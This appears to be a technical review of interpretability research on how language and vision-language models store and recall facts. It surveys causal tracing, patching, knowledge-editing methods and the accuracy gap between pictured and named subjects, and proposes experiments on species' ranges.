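The heads that read from the subject raise the logit of their attribute even when it is irrelevant. For example, one raised "basketball" for "Michael Jordan is from the country of". The heads that read from the relation raise "Italy" and "Spain" by similar amounts, so their effects nearly cancel in a logit difference between the two and are easy to overlook. If species work the same way, the words "is native to" would raise a set of places regardless of the animal, and a model with no information about an obscure moth would still give one continent a higher probability than the others.

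### What later experiments changed

The account of enrichment followed by extraction has held up, though later work has added to it. In *Too Late to Recall*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) used attribution patching on the text backbones of several vision-language models. They found the same two important sites, one in early layers at the entity's name and the other in middle-to-late layers at the final position. Whether an image activates the early-layer site is a separate question.

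The balance between MLPs and attention depends on the model family. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated the tracing on 17 models. GPT and most Llama models behaved as Meng and colleagues had described, but in Qwen models, restoring the early attention layers at the end of the name also had a large effect. Further tests gave conflicting evidence about attention's role. In a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, holding the most influential attention layers at their corrupted values removed only 8% of the effect, compared with 84% for MLPs, but zeroing attention outputs over five layers at a time did substantial damage. Choe and colleagues think information bypassed the blocked layers in the first test. This is plausible, but the difference may also arise because zeroing five layers is a much rougher intervention. The safe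 conclusion is that early attention contributes in Qwen, so a search for ranges in a Qwen-based model should examine attention as well as MLPs.

The answer appears abruptly at the final position. Rana (2026), in *The Shape of Wisdom*, asked four models 2,256 questions whose answers recur, including which country a town is in. For each answer, Rana averaged the hidden states of the questions that produced it, then checked whether the state for a new question was nearest the average for the answer the model gave. In Llama-3.1-8B, it was for 32% of questions at layer 14 and 71% at layer 15. Across the four models, the jump came between 47% and 71% of the way through the layers.

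Moving a state from the average for a wrong answer to the average for the right one corrected 83 to 97% of errors late in the network and almost none before the jump. Rana acknowledges that an edit so close to the output could be little more than writing in the answer. The sharp change at the jump is better evidence that the model uses these states. A country's average, taken from questions about people's citizenship, also worked for towns and films, so by this stage the state represents the answer "Argentina" regardless of the kind of fact being asked about. A similar average for "Asia" would show when the tiger's continent reaches the final position, but little about how the model stores the tiger's range.

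Two other studies deal with facts that have several right answers, which makes them more like species' ranges. In *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, Yan and Jia (2025) had Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B name three cities in a country, three songs by an artist or three films with an actor. At each step, the MLPs raised the scores of all three answers, including those already given. Later layers then lowered the scores of the repeats. A model listing the countries where tigers live may do the same, but while any three French cities will do, a list of range countries must include every one and stop after the last.

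*Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (Niwa, Kaneko and Inui, 2026) studied facts that depend on a year. Cristiano Ronaldo played for Real Madrid in 2010 and Juventus in 2020, so to complete "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for", the model must choose between stored answers. In four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the year affected the choice by two routes. It changed the hidden state at the end of the player's name, and it reached the final position directly, where MLPs turned it into a preference for one club. The effects of the two routes were roughly additive, and the models used both on most questions.

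The route through the name supplied 64 to 75% of the combined effect for political offices but only 20 to 46% for sports teams. Niwa and colleagues didn't test places as conditions, so the share for "native to" is not yet known. Species ranges also change over time. A tiger in Turkey was possible in 1950 but isn't now, and this design would need little change to study how models handle such cases.

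### Adapting the methods to a range

All of these measurements track a single right answer, but "The tiger is native to" has more than one. Suppose "Asia" has a probability of 0.40 in the clean run, 0.10 in the corrupted run, and 0.15 after an experimenter restores one state, while "India" has probabilities of 0.25, 0.05, and 0.45. The state looks unimportant if the experimenter measures only "Asia", because the indirect effect is 0.05, but the effect is 0.45 when both words are counted.

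Adding up the probabilities of all acceptable answers helps, but it requires deciding which answers are acceptable, and the most common words still dominate the total. The first token can also be ambiguous. "South" begins South Asia, South Africa and South America, and many place names could follow "native to the". A name such as "Andean flamingo" contains the answer, so adding noise to it removes that clue as well as the species' identity. Even a perfect trace of "Asia" would find only where the model stores the tiger's continent, and would miss whatever lets it place wild tigers in India but not in Sri Lanka.

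A contrast between two similar species avoids several of these problems. Orangutans live in Asia and gorillas in Africa, and both are great apes of tropical forests. An experimenter could give a model "In the wild, the orangutan lives on the continent of" and the same sentence about the gorilla, then copy activations from the first run into the second. The score would be the logit of "Asia" minus the logit of "Africa", and the recovery would be

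$$R = \frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{gorilla}}}{D_{\text{orangutan}} - D_{\text{gorilla}}},$$

where each $D$ is the score in one run. With scores of 4 for the orangutan, −3 for the gorilla and 2.6 after patching, the recovery is 5.6 / 7, or 0.8.

Copying the whole hidden state at the end of the name in an early layer from an orangutan prompt into a gorilla prompt would almost certainly change the continent the model gives, but it would show very little, because it amounts to replacing the word "gorilla" with "orangutan". Copying the output of one MLP or head is more informative. The same patch should then be tested on a question about something else, such as the colour of the animal's fur. If it changes that answer too, the component carries general information about the species. Patching in a chimpanzee, another African ape, should not change the continent. Lions would be a poor choice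 for the African animal because a population survives in India.

Species confined to one country allow a finer contrast. The gelada lives only in Ethiopia and the golden snub-nosed monkey only in China, and both are mountain monkeys whose countries' names begin with different tokens. But such species are often obscure, and models small enough for these experiments may not contain the facts. It is also unusual for a single word to describe a species' range, so a result for these species might not extend to the tiger.

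Yes-or-no questions come closest to testing the range as an area. An experimenter could ask the model whether wild tigers live in India and whether they live in Sri Lanka, copy activations between the two runs, and score the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no". A general preference for one of the two words would cancel out because it affects both questions. Leopards can serve as a control because they live in both countries. A component that separates India from Sri Lanka for tigers but not for leopards probably carries something about the edge of the tiger's range. Extending the test to every country would give a rough map of what each component contributes. Patching every component for every country would take far too many runs, so the experimenter would have to use attribution patching to choose which components to test.

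## Tracing and editing a fact when the question refers to an image

A question such as "Which city is this building located in?" contains no name for an experimenter to corrupt, because the language model gets the building's identity from the visual tokens. Researchers have adapted both tracing and editing to such questions. Their experiments use landmarks, people, books and films, so the claims below about animals are inferences.

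### Why noise spoils the trace

An ordinary trace adds noise to the subject's name, which is usually fewer than five tokens long. Hiding a building in a photograph requires adding noise to every visual token as well as to the words "this building". Basu, Grayson and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Information Storage and Transfer in Multi-modal Large Language Models*, studied LLaVA, which has 576 visual tokens, and a multimodal version of the small language model Phi-2, which has 729. After adding noise, they could not recover the right answer by restoring any part of the model, even ten layers at a time.

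This is probably because restoring the state at one position leaves hundreds of others damaged, and later layers still read from them. In a text prompt, restoring the state at the last token of "Space Needle" can repair much of the damage, but an image may have no equivalent token.

Tracing with noise doesn't always fail. *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (2026) traced how vision-language models judge whether a situation is safe. Adding noise to all the visual tokens changed the verdict less reliably than swapping in a closely matched image, but when it did change the verdict, the layer it identified was within two layers of the one found with matched images. However, that experiment restored the state at the final position, where the model has already gathered what it needs for the verdict, while someone looking for a stored fact wants to find an earlier step.

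Other researchers corrupt the image differently. *Causal Tracing of Object Representations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) adds noise to the photograph before the encoder processes it, and *What Do VLMs NOTICE?* (2024) replaces one image with another, such as a puppy with a goat. A suitable swap for studying species ranges could be an orangutan with a gorilla. The choice of corruption matters because it can change where in the model the effect appears, as *Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes.

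### Replacing the words that point to the image

Basu and colleagues kept the image and changed the words that refer to it. In the clean run, the model receives a photograph of the Space Needle and the question "Which city is this building located in?" In the corrupted run, the photograph is the same, but "Taj Mahal" replaces "this building". The question no longer depends on the photograph, and "Seattle" becomes unlikely. In another example, with a picture of Vinson Massif, a mountain in Antarctica, they replaced "this place" with "Paris city". They then restored MLP or attention outputs from the clean run, as in an ordinary trace.

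Only a few tokens differ between the runs, so restoring one layer can have a visible effect. But the method can't be used to find anything at the visual tokens. In LLaVA these come before the question, so their states are the same in both runs even though the question changes. Copying them has no effect, even if the model recognises the building at those tokens.

A large effect at the words "this building" is also ambiguous. The restored MLP may supply the fact that the building is in Seattle, or it may only restore the reference to the photograph, so that later layers can work out the building and its city. To separate these explanations, one could copy the MLP's output from a run with a photograph of the Colosseum into the corrupted run with the Space Needle. If the model then answers "Rome", the output carried information about the Colosseum, whereas "Seattle" would suggest it carried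 little more than the reference to the photograph.

Basu and colleagues report that the test set, VQA-Constraints, has 9,700 questions, but the parts they list add up to about 7,700. About 5,000 are general-knowledge questions about photographs. Another 1,500 are about naming a film by the director in the picture, and 1,200 are adapted from the facts that Meng and colleagues used for text models, including facts about countries and places. None of the printed examples is about where a species lives.

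### Early layers and late visual tokens

In the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA, the MLPs with the largest effects were in layers 1 to 4. When the researchers asked a text model with the same backbone the same kind of question in words, the MLPs in layers 4 to 7 had the largest effects. Restoring a single layer produced a clear effect in LLaVA, but in the text model the researchers had to restore five neighbouring layers. Multimodal Phi-2 also showed effects in its early layers. Early attention layers mattered too, but less than the MLPs when the researchers restored one layer at a time.

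Basu and colleagues conclude that the model retrieves facts earlier, and draws on less of its parametric knowledge, when the question refers to an image. But the difference in depth is small. The two ranges meet at layer 4, and restoring five layers together makes the text model's result less precise. Later experiments, covered in the next section, also suggest that the model often identifies the pictured subject only after these early layers.

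The pattern was different when the question added a condition in words, such as asking for a film by "this director" from 2006. The researchers had to restore at least six layers together to see an effect at the words for the condition, and the effects extended into the middle layers. "Is this animal native to Sri Lanka?", asked about a photo of a tiger, also combines an image with a condition in words, so tracing that fact might require restoring several layers at once.

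To follow the information from the image to the answer, Basu and colleagues calculated how much attention adds to token $i$ from token $j$:

$$a_{ij} = \sum_h A^h_{ij}\,(x_j W_v^h)\,W_o^h.$$

Here $x_j$ is the hidden state at token $j$, $A^h_{ij}$ is the weight that head $h$ gives to it, and the two $W$s are that head's weight matrices. The largest contributions from the image to the words "this building" came in the first attention layer, mostly from about 36 visual tokens near the end of the sequence, numbers 540 to 576. If the tokens run row by row from the top left, these cover the bottom row of the photograph and the right half of the row above it, and may show only pavement.

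Basu and colleagues suggest that these tokens summarise the image, but didn't test this. Encoders can also produce a few tokens with unusually large values, which *Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models* mentions as another reason why only a few visual tokens may seem to matter. A large attention contribution doesn't prove that the answer depends on it. Blocking those 36 tokens and checking whether "Seattle" becomes less likely would be a more direct test.

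Attention in the middle layers, mainly 16 and 17, then carries information from "this building" to the final position. This resembles the last step of recall in text models. The attention contributions were larger for right answers than for wrong ones, but they were a weak guide to accuracy. A randomly chosen right answer had a larger contribution than a randomly chosen wrong one 63% of the time, where chance is 50%. The probability the model assigned to its answer was a better guide, and was higher for the right answer 76% of the time.

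### Writing a new fact with MultEdit

Basu and colleagues then tried to change facts in the layers that their traces had identified. Their algorithm, MultEdit, alters only $W_{\mathrm{down}}$, the matrix that produces an MLP's output, in one early layer. It relies on the key-and-value interpretation of MLPs and has three steps:

1. Run the model on the photograph and question, and record the input to $W_{\mathrm{down}}$ at the last token of the words that refer to the image. This vector is the key, $k$.
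2. Adjust the MLP's output at that position by gradient descent until the desired answer becomes likely. The resulting vector is the new value, $z^*$.
3. Find weights $W$ that turn $k$ into something close to $z^*$ without moving far from the old weights, $W_0$.

The third step minimises

$$\lVert Wk-z^*\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert W-W_0\rVert^2,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the penalty for changing the weights. The solution is

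$$W=(\lambda W_0+z^*k^\top)(\lambda I+kk^\top)^{-1},$$

which simplifies to

$$W=W_0+\frac{(z^*-W_0k)\,k^\top}{\lambda+k^\top k}.$$

In the simplified form, the edit changes the MLP's output for a different input $x$ by $(z^*-W_0k)$ multiplied by $k^\top x/(\lambda+k^\top k)$. Suppose $k^\top k=1$ and $\lambda=0.01$, the value the researchers chose. The edited question then receives 99% of the intended change, while an input with $k^\top x=0.1$ receives about 10%. The edit therefore has little effect on another question only if that question produces a sufficiently different input at this layer.

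The first test used about 450 questions that LLaVA had answered wrongly, mostly about well-known places, people and companies. Editing raised the average probability of the right answer from 0.07 to 0.82, and it was 0.76 when the researchers reworded the questions. The second test used rare landmarks from Encyclopedic VQA, a set of questions about detailed properties of specific things. A typical question was which country a pictured lake, island or house was in. After editing, the average probability of the right answer was 0.83, or 0.79 for reworded questions. Accuracy on unrelated questions fell by about 1.5% in both tests. MultEdit did better than two forms of fine-tuning.

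MultEdit can therefore make LLaVA place a pictured lake in the right country, but the tests don't show whether the new answer applies to that lake, to other lakes as well, or only to that photograph. The best results came from editing layer 2, where the key comes from the last token of "this lake". If little information about the particular lake has reached that token, a photograph of another lake will produce almost the same key, and the model may place both lakes in the same country. The unrelated questions were about films and general knowledge, so they could easily fail to reveal this error. Rewording the question also doesn't test whether the edit works on a second photograph of the same lake.

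### Whether a successful edit shows where the fact was

Basu and colleagues present MultEdit as support for their tracing results. Edits to early layers worked best, but the researchers acknowledge that edits to middle and later layers also had some success.

Hase and colleagues found a mismatch between tracing and editing in GPT-J, which weakens that support. At layer 6, a standard choice for editing, facts with stronger traces were slightly harder to change, with a correlation of −0.13. They then tried tasks that might match tracing better, such as erasing a fact, strengthening it or making the model produce it from a noisy prompt. Tracing still explained at most another 3.2% of the variation in success.

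Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override what several other layers add to the residual stream. If so, tracing can correctly identify where hidden states carry a fact even though the editing results don't match, because editing shows where someone can change the output.

Wang and Veitch (2025) present a stronger challenge in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* They tried to make a text model, Alpaca-7B, answer more truthfully by intervening in 16 of its 1,024 attention heads. With a simple intervention, the heads where probes best separated true from false answers worked much better than random ones, which seemed to be good evidence that truthfulness was located in those heads. But when they optimised the intervention, random heads often worked just as well, and both did about as well as fine-tuning the whole model. Of 24 random heads they tried one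 at a time, five were as effective as full fine-tuning, and none of the five had high probe accuracy.

Truthfulness is a general tendency, so it may be easier to influence from many places in the model than a single fact, such as which country a lake is in. But MultEdit also optimises the vector it inserts, so it could succeed in a layer that had no part in storing the original fact. The better results in early layers are only modest evidence that the fact is stored there, because the timing of the edit could also explain them. A change at "this lake" affects the answer only if attention later copies it to the final position, and most of that copying happens in layers 16 and 17. An edit after those layers would come too late, wherever the model had stored the country.

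### Whether an edit made with an image holds in text

If a model uses the same stored fact whether a question contains a picture or a name, editing the fact with one should also change the answer with the other. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Knowledge be Transferred from Unimodal to Multimodal?*, edited facts in text and then asked about them with images. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct When Paired, Wrong When Split*, compared edited models on questions with an image and questions in text alone. The table below shows their results for the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5. The datasets differ, so the useful comparison is within each row.

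| Study and editing method | Edited with | Success in the same form | Success in the other form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues, ROME | Text | 97.8% | 30.6% |
| Fang and colleagues, MEND | Text | 98.6% | 67.9% |
| Fang and colleagues, fine-tuning | Text | 100% | 99.3% |
| Fu and colleagues, FiNE | Image and text | 97.0% | 92.7% |
| Fu and colleagues, fine-tuning | Image and text | 100% | 99.7% |

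Meng and colleagues based ROME on their traces. MEND trains a second network to calculate the change in weights, and FiNE edits individual MLP neurons. Transfer from image to text was weaker in other models. FiNE's score fell from 92.3% to 79.8% in Qwen-VL and from 86.5% to 68.3% in InstructBLIP, an older model.

Fine-tuning appears to solve the problem, but mostly by damaging other answers. When Fang and colleagues asked the same question about a different subject, the model fine-tuned on text answered correctly only 30.7% of the time, compared with 57.9% after ROME. The fine-tuned model had often learned to give the new answer to any question of that form.

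ROME's poor transfer makes sense because, like MultEdit, it ties the new answer to a particular key. An edit made at the end of a book's title has little effect on a question about "the book in the image" if those words produce a different input to the edited MLP. Fang and colleagues also compared the neurons that mattered when the question used an image with those that mattered when it used only text. ROME's edits transferred 76% of the time for facts where at least 15% of the neurons used with the image also mattered in text, but only 1.5% of the time where the overlap was 5% or less. The image and the name therefore seem to share much more of their route to some facts than to others.

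Fu and colleagues argue that these models keep knowledge in separate pathways for images and text. In InstructBLIP, the 1,000 most influential neurons for text questions had an overlap score of only 0.022 with those for image questions, although the score in Qwen-VL was about 0.3. But when a question included both the image and the subject's name, the overlap with the image-question neurons in InstructBLIP was about 0.93. Since the model had the name, it could have recalled the fact as it did in text, so the neurons may partly reflect the presence of an image rather than where the fact is stored.

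Repeating the neuron comparison with a black image added to each text question would show how much of the separation comes from having any image at all. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *MC-MKE*, used a black image when editing text facts, and found that replacing it with a white image or random noise made little difference to accuracy.

Fu and colleagues' own editing results also suggest that the routes for text and image questions are partly shared. They selected one group of LLaVA's neurons using text questions and another using image questions. Editing only the text-selected group produced the new answer for 65.9% of text questions and 25.8% of image questions. Editing only the image-selected group produced it for 63.9% of text questions and 88.5% of image questions. Editing both groups produced it for more than 90% of each type.

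Text edits transfer even less well to pictures that a model generates. *Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested edits to visible attributes and to facts such as location and occupation in three models that produce both text and images. The edits succeeded in text up to about 92% of the time, but no more than 18.5% of the generated images reflected the new fact. Having the model write out the relevant facts before drawing raised the best score for one model, Ovis-U1, from 9.7% to 28.3%. The low image scores are weak evidence that facts are stored separately for text and images, because a model may have the new location and still fail to draw anything that identifies it.

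### Changing the fact or changing the subject

An edit can also produce the right words by changing who or what the model identifies in the picture. Zhang and colleagues tested this by teaching models a new identity for a picture, then asking for a fact about the new subject. After they fine-tuned its language model, InstructBLIP gave the new name 98.5% of the time but the matching fact only 9.1% of the time. Similarly, a model taught to call a photographed gorilla an orangutan might still say the animal lives in Africa.

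Wu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Entity Identity Confusion in Multimodal Knowledge Editing*, found that changing whom a model identifies in a photograph can also corrupt its text-only answers about the original person's name. In one of their examples, an edit teaches the model to identify a photograph of Joe Biden as Donald Trump. When asked in text alone for Biden's full name, the edited model may then answer "Donald Trump". After fine-tuning, LLaVA made this kind of mistake 99.1% of the time, compared with a score of 26.1% before editing. Yet when the researchers asked for other facts about the person in the photograph, it still gave the original person's 72.3% of the time. The edit had linked the two names but did little to change whom the model recognised.

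Fine-tuning only shallow layers reduced the confusion to 45.1%, while the edit still succeeded 99.5% of the time. As the researchers edited deeper layers, confusion rose slowly at first and then steeply. They interpret this as a sign that early layers identify the person or thing in the image and later layers supply facts about it. If so, a MultEdit change at layer 2 might alter which lake the model identifies in the photograph, or attach a country to that photograph, without changing what the model has stored about the lake.

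Han, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering and mitigating transient blindness in multimodal model editing*, also conclude that tests adapted from text editing overstate success with images. Testing an edit to a fact about a species would require several follow-up questions. Suppose an experimenter uses one photograph of an orangutan to teach LLaVA that the animal lives in Africa. The experimenter should then ask where orangutans live without showing an image, repeat the original question with a second orangutan photograph, and ask the model to name the animal in each picture. A photograph of a gibbon, another Asian ape, would show whether the edit had spread to other animals. If the model answers "Africa" to the text question and for both orangutan photographs, but still names the orangutan correctly and places the gibbon in Asia, the edit has probably changed a fact that the model uses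 for both images and text.

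## Why late recognition of the picture blocks recall

To tell from a photograph which country the Perito Moreno Glacier is in, a vision-language model must first identify the glacier from the visual tokens and then recall that it is in Argentina. Venhoff and colleagues use this example to explain how a model can recognise something in a picture and still get a fact about it wrong, even though its backbone gets the same fact right in text.

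The difficulty comes from the fixed order of the layers. When a question names the glacier, the early MLPs at the end of the name can add "Argentina" to the hidden state. But if the glacier appears only in a photograph, the model may not identify it until the middle layers. By then the early MLPs have already processed a vaguer representation, perhaps of just ice and mountains, and the model can't run them again before it produces its next token.

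If this account is right, "Where is this animal native to?", asked about a picture of a tiger, is harder for a model to answer than "Where is the tiger native to?", even if the model can name the animal in the picture. Most of the evidence comes from landmarks, people, paintings and logos, so applying the account to species' ranges is an inference.

### How much accuracy models lose

The clearest measurements come from Cohen, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models*. They built PopVQA, a set of 15,395 pictures of well-known people, landmarks, paintings and brand logos, with at least two factual questions about each subject. They asked each model to name the subject of every picture and kept only the pictures whose subject it named correctly. Then they asked each factual question twice, once with the picture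 and once with the subject's name. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over subjects.

| Model | All subjects, pictured | All subjects, named | Landmarks, pictured | Landmarks, named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 27.6 | 45.3 | 28.0 | 50.2 |
| LLaVA-MORE-8B with CLIP | 21.6 | 37.8 | 25.0 | 48.6 |
| LLaVA-MORE-8B with SigLIP | 20.1 | 37.7 | 25.9 | 45.9 |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 53.4 | 65.6 | 53.4 | 65.5 |
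| Qwen2-VL | 43.3 | 47.6 | 47.4 | 48.9 |

When shown pictures of these landmarks, LLaVA-1.5-7B could name all of them, but it answered little more than half as many questions about them as it did when the text named them. When Cohen and colleagues asked for the spouse or parent of the person in a picture, models often gave that person's own name. This mistake also fits the two-step account, because the models seem to have completed only the first step.

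Qwen2-VL's small overall gap is an average of very different results. Its accuracy fell from 54.4% to 41.8% for celebrities but rose from 27.6% to 44.5% for paintings, probably because a painting contains clues that help the model guess. Similarly, a model could answer "Africa" because a photograph of an animal shows a savanna in the background, without recalling anything about the species. A small gap on questions about where a species lives therefore wouldn't prove that recall from pictures works well.

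Venhoff and colleagues compared 14 vision-language models with their text backbones. GPT-4.1 wrote questions about pictures from Wikipedia, and for each model the researchers collected 1,000 questions about things it had identified correctly. The text backbone received the name instead of the picture. Eleven of the 14 vision-language models did worse than their text backbones.

The published drops are relative, which makes them look large. LLaVA-1.5-7B's drop of 36.7%, for example, is a fall from 30% to 19%, or 11 percentage points. The table below gives the percentage of correct answers for half of the models, with and without a prompt to reason step by step.

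| Model | Named | Pictured | Named, step by step | Pictured, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 30 | 19 | 35 | 18 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 44 | 28 | 45 | 37 |
| LLaVA-MORE-8B | 41 | 23 | 46 | 28 |
| Pixtral-12B | 41 | 36 | 45 | 48 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30 | 28 | 35 | 43 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 40 | 40 | 41 | 46 |
| GPT-4o | 77 | 73 | 79 | 79 |

On 1,000 questions, a difference of two or three points could be chance, so the count of eleven probably includes a couple of models without a real problem. Qwen2.5-VL-7B dropped two points and Gemini 2.0 Flash dropped three. The large losses were in the LLaVA models, which add an adapter to an existing text model and train it on relatively little image data. Qwen2.5-VL also uses an adapter, but its developers trained it on over 4 trillion tokens of multimodal data.

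The comparison with a backbone has a weakness. Training LLaVA on images also changed the backbone's weights, which may have erased some of the missing facts. Cohen and colleagues avoided this problem by giving both forms of the question to the same vision-language model, and still found a large gap.

### When the picture reaches the question

Cohen and colleagues tested how late the models recognise a subject by asking LLaVA to name the subjects of paired pictures, such as one of the basketball player LeBron James and one of the Spotify logo. They then copied the hidden states of all the visual tokens from the Spotify run into the LeBron James run at a single layer. If the model then answered "Spotify", the rest of the sequence was still relying on the visual tokens at that layer, whereas if it still answered "LeBron James", the subject's identity had already passed to other tokens.

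In LLaVA-1.5-7B, swaps at layers up to 14 changed the answer every time, and the original answer took over suddenly at layer 20. This change happened at layer 17 in LLaVA-MORE with the SigLIP encoder and at layer 24 with CLIP. Each model has 32 layers, so between 8 and 15 layers remain for anything that depends on knowing the subject.

These numbers mark the latest point at which recognition could happen. The question's tokens may have received the first identity much earlier and then replaced it when a different one arrived. The prompt also asked only for a name, so the experiment doesn't measure when the model recalls a fact.

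A further experiment suggests that some visual tokens carry the identity from the start. Cohen and colleagues copied the visual tokens' hidden states from an early layer into every layer up to 20, so that the model could read them but not process them further. With the states frozen from the first layer, LLaVA-MORE still named almost half of the subjects with the SigLIP encoder and over 30% with CLIP, so the encoder had already supplied enough information to recognize those subjects. LLaVA-1.5-7B depended more on the backbone and caught up with the other two models only after it had processed the visual tokens for about 13 layers.

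The gap was no smaller for subjects that a model could identify early, although it should be if late recognition causes the gap. With CLIP, LLaVA-MORE lost 18.2 points on subjects identifiable from the first few layers and 15.4 points on the others. With SigLIP, it lost 18.3 and 17.0 points.

The models also knew more about the subjects they identified early, so the result weakens the account less than it seems to. As a share of the score with the name, the loss was slightly smaller for those subjects. For CLIP it was 41% compared with 44%, and for SigLIP it was 44% compared with 50%. But identifying a subject early clearly didn't remove the problem. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the information is in the visual tokens but reaches the question's tokens too late to help.

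### The early layers that LLaVA doesn't use

To look for the missing step, Venhoff and colleagues repeated the attribution patching that had found two important sites in the text backbones, but added noise to the visual tokens instead of the name. In Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the visual tokens activated an early site like the one at the name in text. In the three LLaVA models they examined, only the later site at the final position was active.

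They then tried to supply what LLaVA was missing. For each of the three models, they chose 100 questions that LLaVA got wrong but its text backbone got right. They saved the outputs of the backbone's early MLPs while it processed the name, then inserted them into LLaVA's run at the position where a gradient estimate predicted the most benefit. This corrected an average of 35% of the answers, compared with 16% when they chose the position at random.

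For the Perito Moreno Glacier, the inserted outputs might already contain "Argentina". The experiment therefore shows that LLaVA can use the outputs of its backbone's early MLPs when they are inserted, but not that late recognition is why it normally lacks them. The gradient estimate also used the backbone's correct answer as its target, which favored the chosen positions over random ones.

Back-patching tests timing more directly by copying a model's own visual states from later layers into earlier ones. If lateness were the whole problem, running the early MLPs again on a clearer representation should help a great deal. Back-patching corrected only 13% of the answers, fewer than inserting the backbone's outputs at random positions did. However, in two of the three models the copied states came from layers 6 to 16, before the changeover that Cohen and colleagues found in LLaVA-1.5-7B and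 LLaVA-MORE. Those states may not have been clear enough, so this test neither confirms nor refutes the account.

Linear probes give better evidence about timing. Venhoff and colleagues trained them to predict which of 50 categories a photograph showed, using the hidden states at the question's tokens. In the LLaVA models, the probes did poorly until the middle-to-late layers and then improved sharply. In Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5-VL, they did well from the first layers. These results are consistent with the finding that LLaVA-MORE's visual tokens can identify a subject from the start, because the probes read only the question's tokens. "Late recognition" may therefore be partly a delay in passing the subject's identity from the visual tokens to the question's tokens.

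The early MLPs don't respond even to an identity that is already in the visual tokens, possibly because its form doesn't match the MLPs' keys, which the backbone learned from text. Venhoff and colleagues compared LLaVA's visual tokens with its backbone's word vectors, before the backbone's layers had processed either. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for unrelated ones, was only about 0.06 to 0.08.

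But visual tokens resemble the language model's representations of text more than this comparison implies. *LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) compared them with the hidden states of words within sentences. GPT-5 judged that the closest matches described the picture for 68% of visual tokens across 15 models, compared with 32% with vectors of isolated words. Visual tokens in the earliest layers were most similar to text from the middle layers, roughly 8 to 16.

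This could explain why early MLPs miss a recognisable subject. An MLP in layer 3 learned from layer 3 text representations, but a visual token at that layer is more similar to text representations from layer 12. Krojer and colleagues didn't test factual recall, though, and their examples match visual tokens with descriptions of visible things, such as the clocks on a tower, which don't necessarily identify the tower.

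A model that misses the early layers may still recall a fact, at least in part. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) finds that text models process each fact over many layers, and that retrieval doesn't happen in any single layer. This redundancy could be why LLaVA-1.5-7B still answers over a quarter of PopVQA's questions from pictures. If a model identifies a tiger late, it might have enough layers left to recall "Asia" but not the finer details of the tiger's range, although no known experiment has tested this.

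### Why another trace found early layers important

Basu and colleagues found large effects in LLaVA's early MLPs when they corrupted the words that refer to the picture. Venhoff and colleagues corrupted the visual tokens instead, so the two sets of results don't necessarily conflict.

Restoring an early MLP output at words such as "this building" may only reconnect the question to the picture, whereas adding noise to the visual tokens tests where the building's identity matters. Early layers can therefore help connect the question to the picture even if LLaVA doesn't recall the building's city there.

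The probe results support this interpretation. If LLaVA's question tokens hold little information about the pictured subject in the early layers, the MLPs at those tokens can't be using it to look up a fact. The effects that Basu and colleagues found in layers 1 to 4 probably came mostly from restoring the reference to the picture.

*What Do VLMs NOTICE?* found a similar difference when it applied both kinds of corruption. Replacing the image showed effects in middle-layer MLPs, while changing the text showed them in early and middle ones. The paper also gives a reason for caution about Venhoff and colleagues' trace. In LLaVA, adding noise to the image showed effects only in the last layer, but using better-matched images revealed them in early and middle layers, so noise may have hidden some early activity. Noise can't easily explain the whole result, because the same method found early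 activity in Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5-VL.

How a picture is corrupted can also change which tokens seem to matter. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) replaced pictures with random noise and restored only the hidden states of the text tokens. This was enough to bring back the right answer, even in tasks where the same states had failed to override a competing picture. So an experimenter tracing how a model recalls an orangutan's continent could reach different conclusions depending on whether the photograph is replaced with noise or with a photograph of a gorilla.

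### Writing the name first

A model can avoid the problem by writing "Perito Moreno Glacier" before it answers, because the early MLPs can then process the name as they would in a question that contained it.

Venhoff and colleagues tested this with a prompt that asked each model to describe the picture, identify the subject, summarise what it knew about the subject and then answer. Thirteen of the 14 models improved. The average gain was 7.8 percentage points, compared with 3.9 when the text models reasoned about a named subject. For Pixtral-12B and Pixtral-Large, the gains were nearly as large as the original gap, or larger. LLaVA-1.5-7B got slightly worse, which the researchers attribute to its less structured answers.

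The prompt also asked the models for a description and a summary of background knowledge, so naming the subject may account for only part of the gain. Qwen2.5-VL-7B improved by 15 points even though it had almost no gap to close. A useful control would ask only for the name and then the answer.

Word order may matter in ordinary descriptions too. "A tiger, a large cat native to Asia" names the species first, but in "a large cat native to Asia, probably a tiger", the model has to give the range while the species is available only from the picture. If late recognition affects recall of ranges, models should make more mistakes about the range when it comes first. An experimenter could test this by having a model describe the same photographs in both orders.

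### Knowledge from text that does reach the picture

In *Cross-Modal Taxonomic Generalization in (Vision-) Language Models*, Xu, Sandoval-Castañeda and colleagues (2026) found that a language model doesn't always need extensive training on images before it can apply what it learned from text, although the LLaVA results might suggest that it does. They connected a Qwen3 language model to DINOv2, an image encoder trained without text, and trained only the adapter between them.

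The training questions, such as "Is there a koala in this image?", asked about 1,216 specific categories, including animals, foods and tools. In the strictest version of the experiment, the adapter's training included no images labelled with any of the 53 broader categories, such as "bird" or "animal". The researchers then asked about those broader categories using new images.

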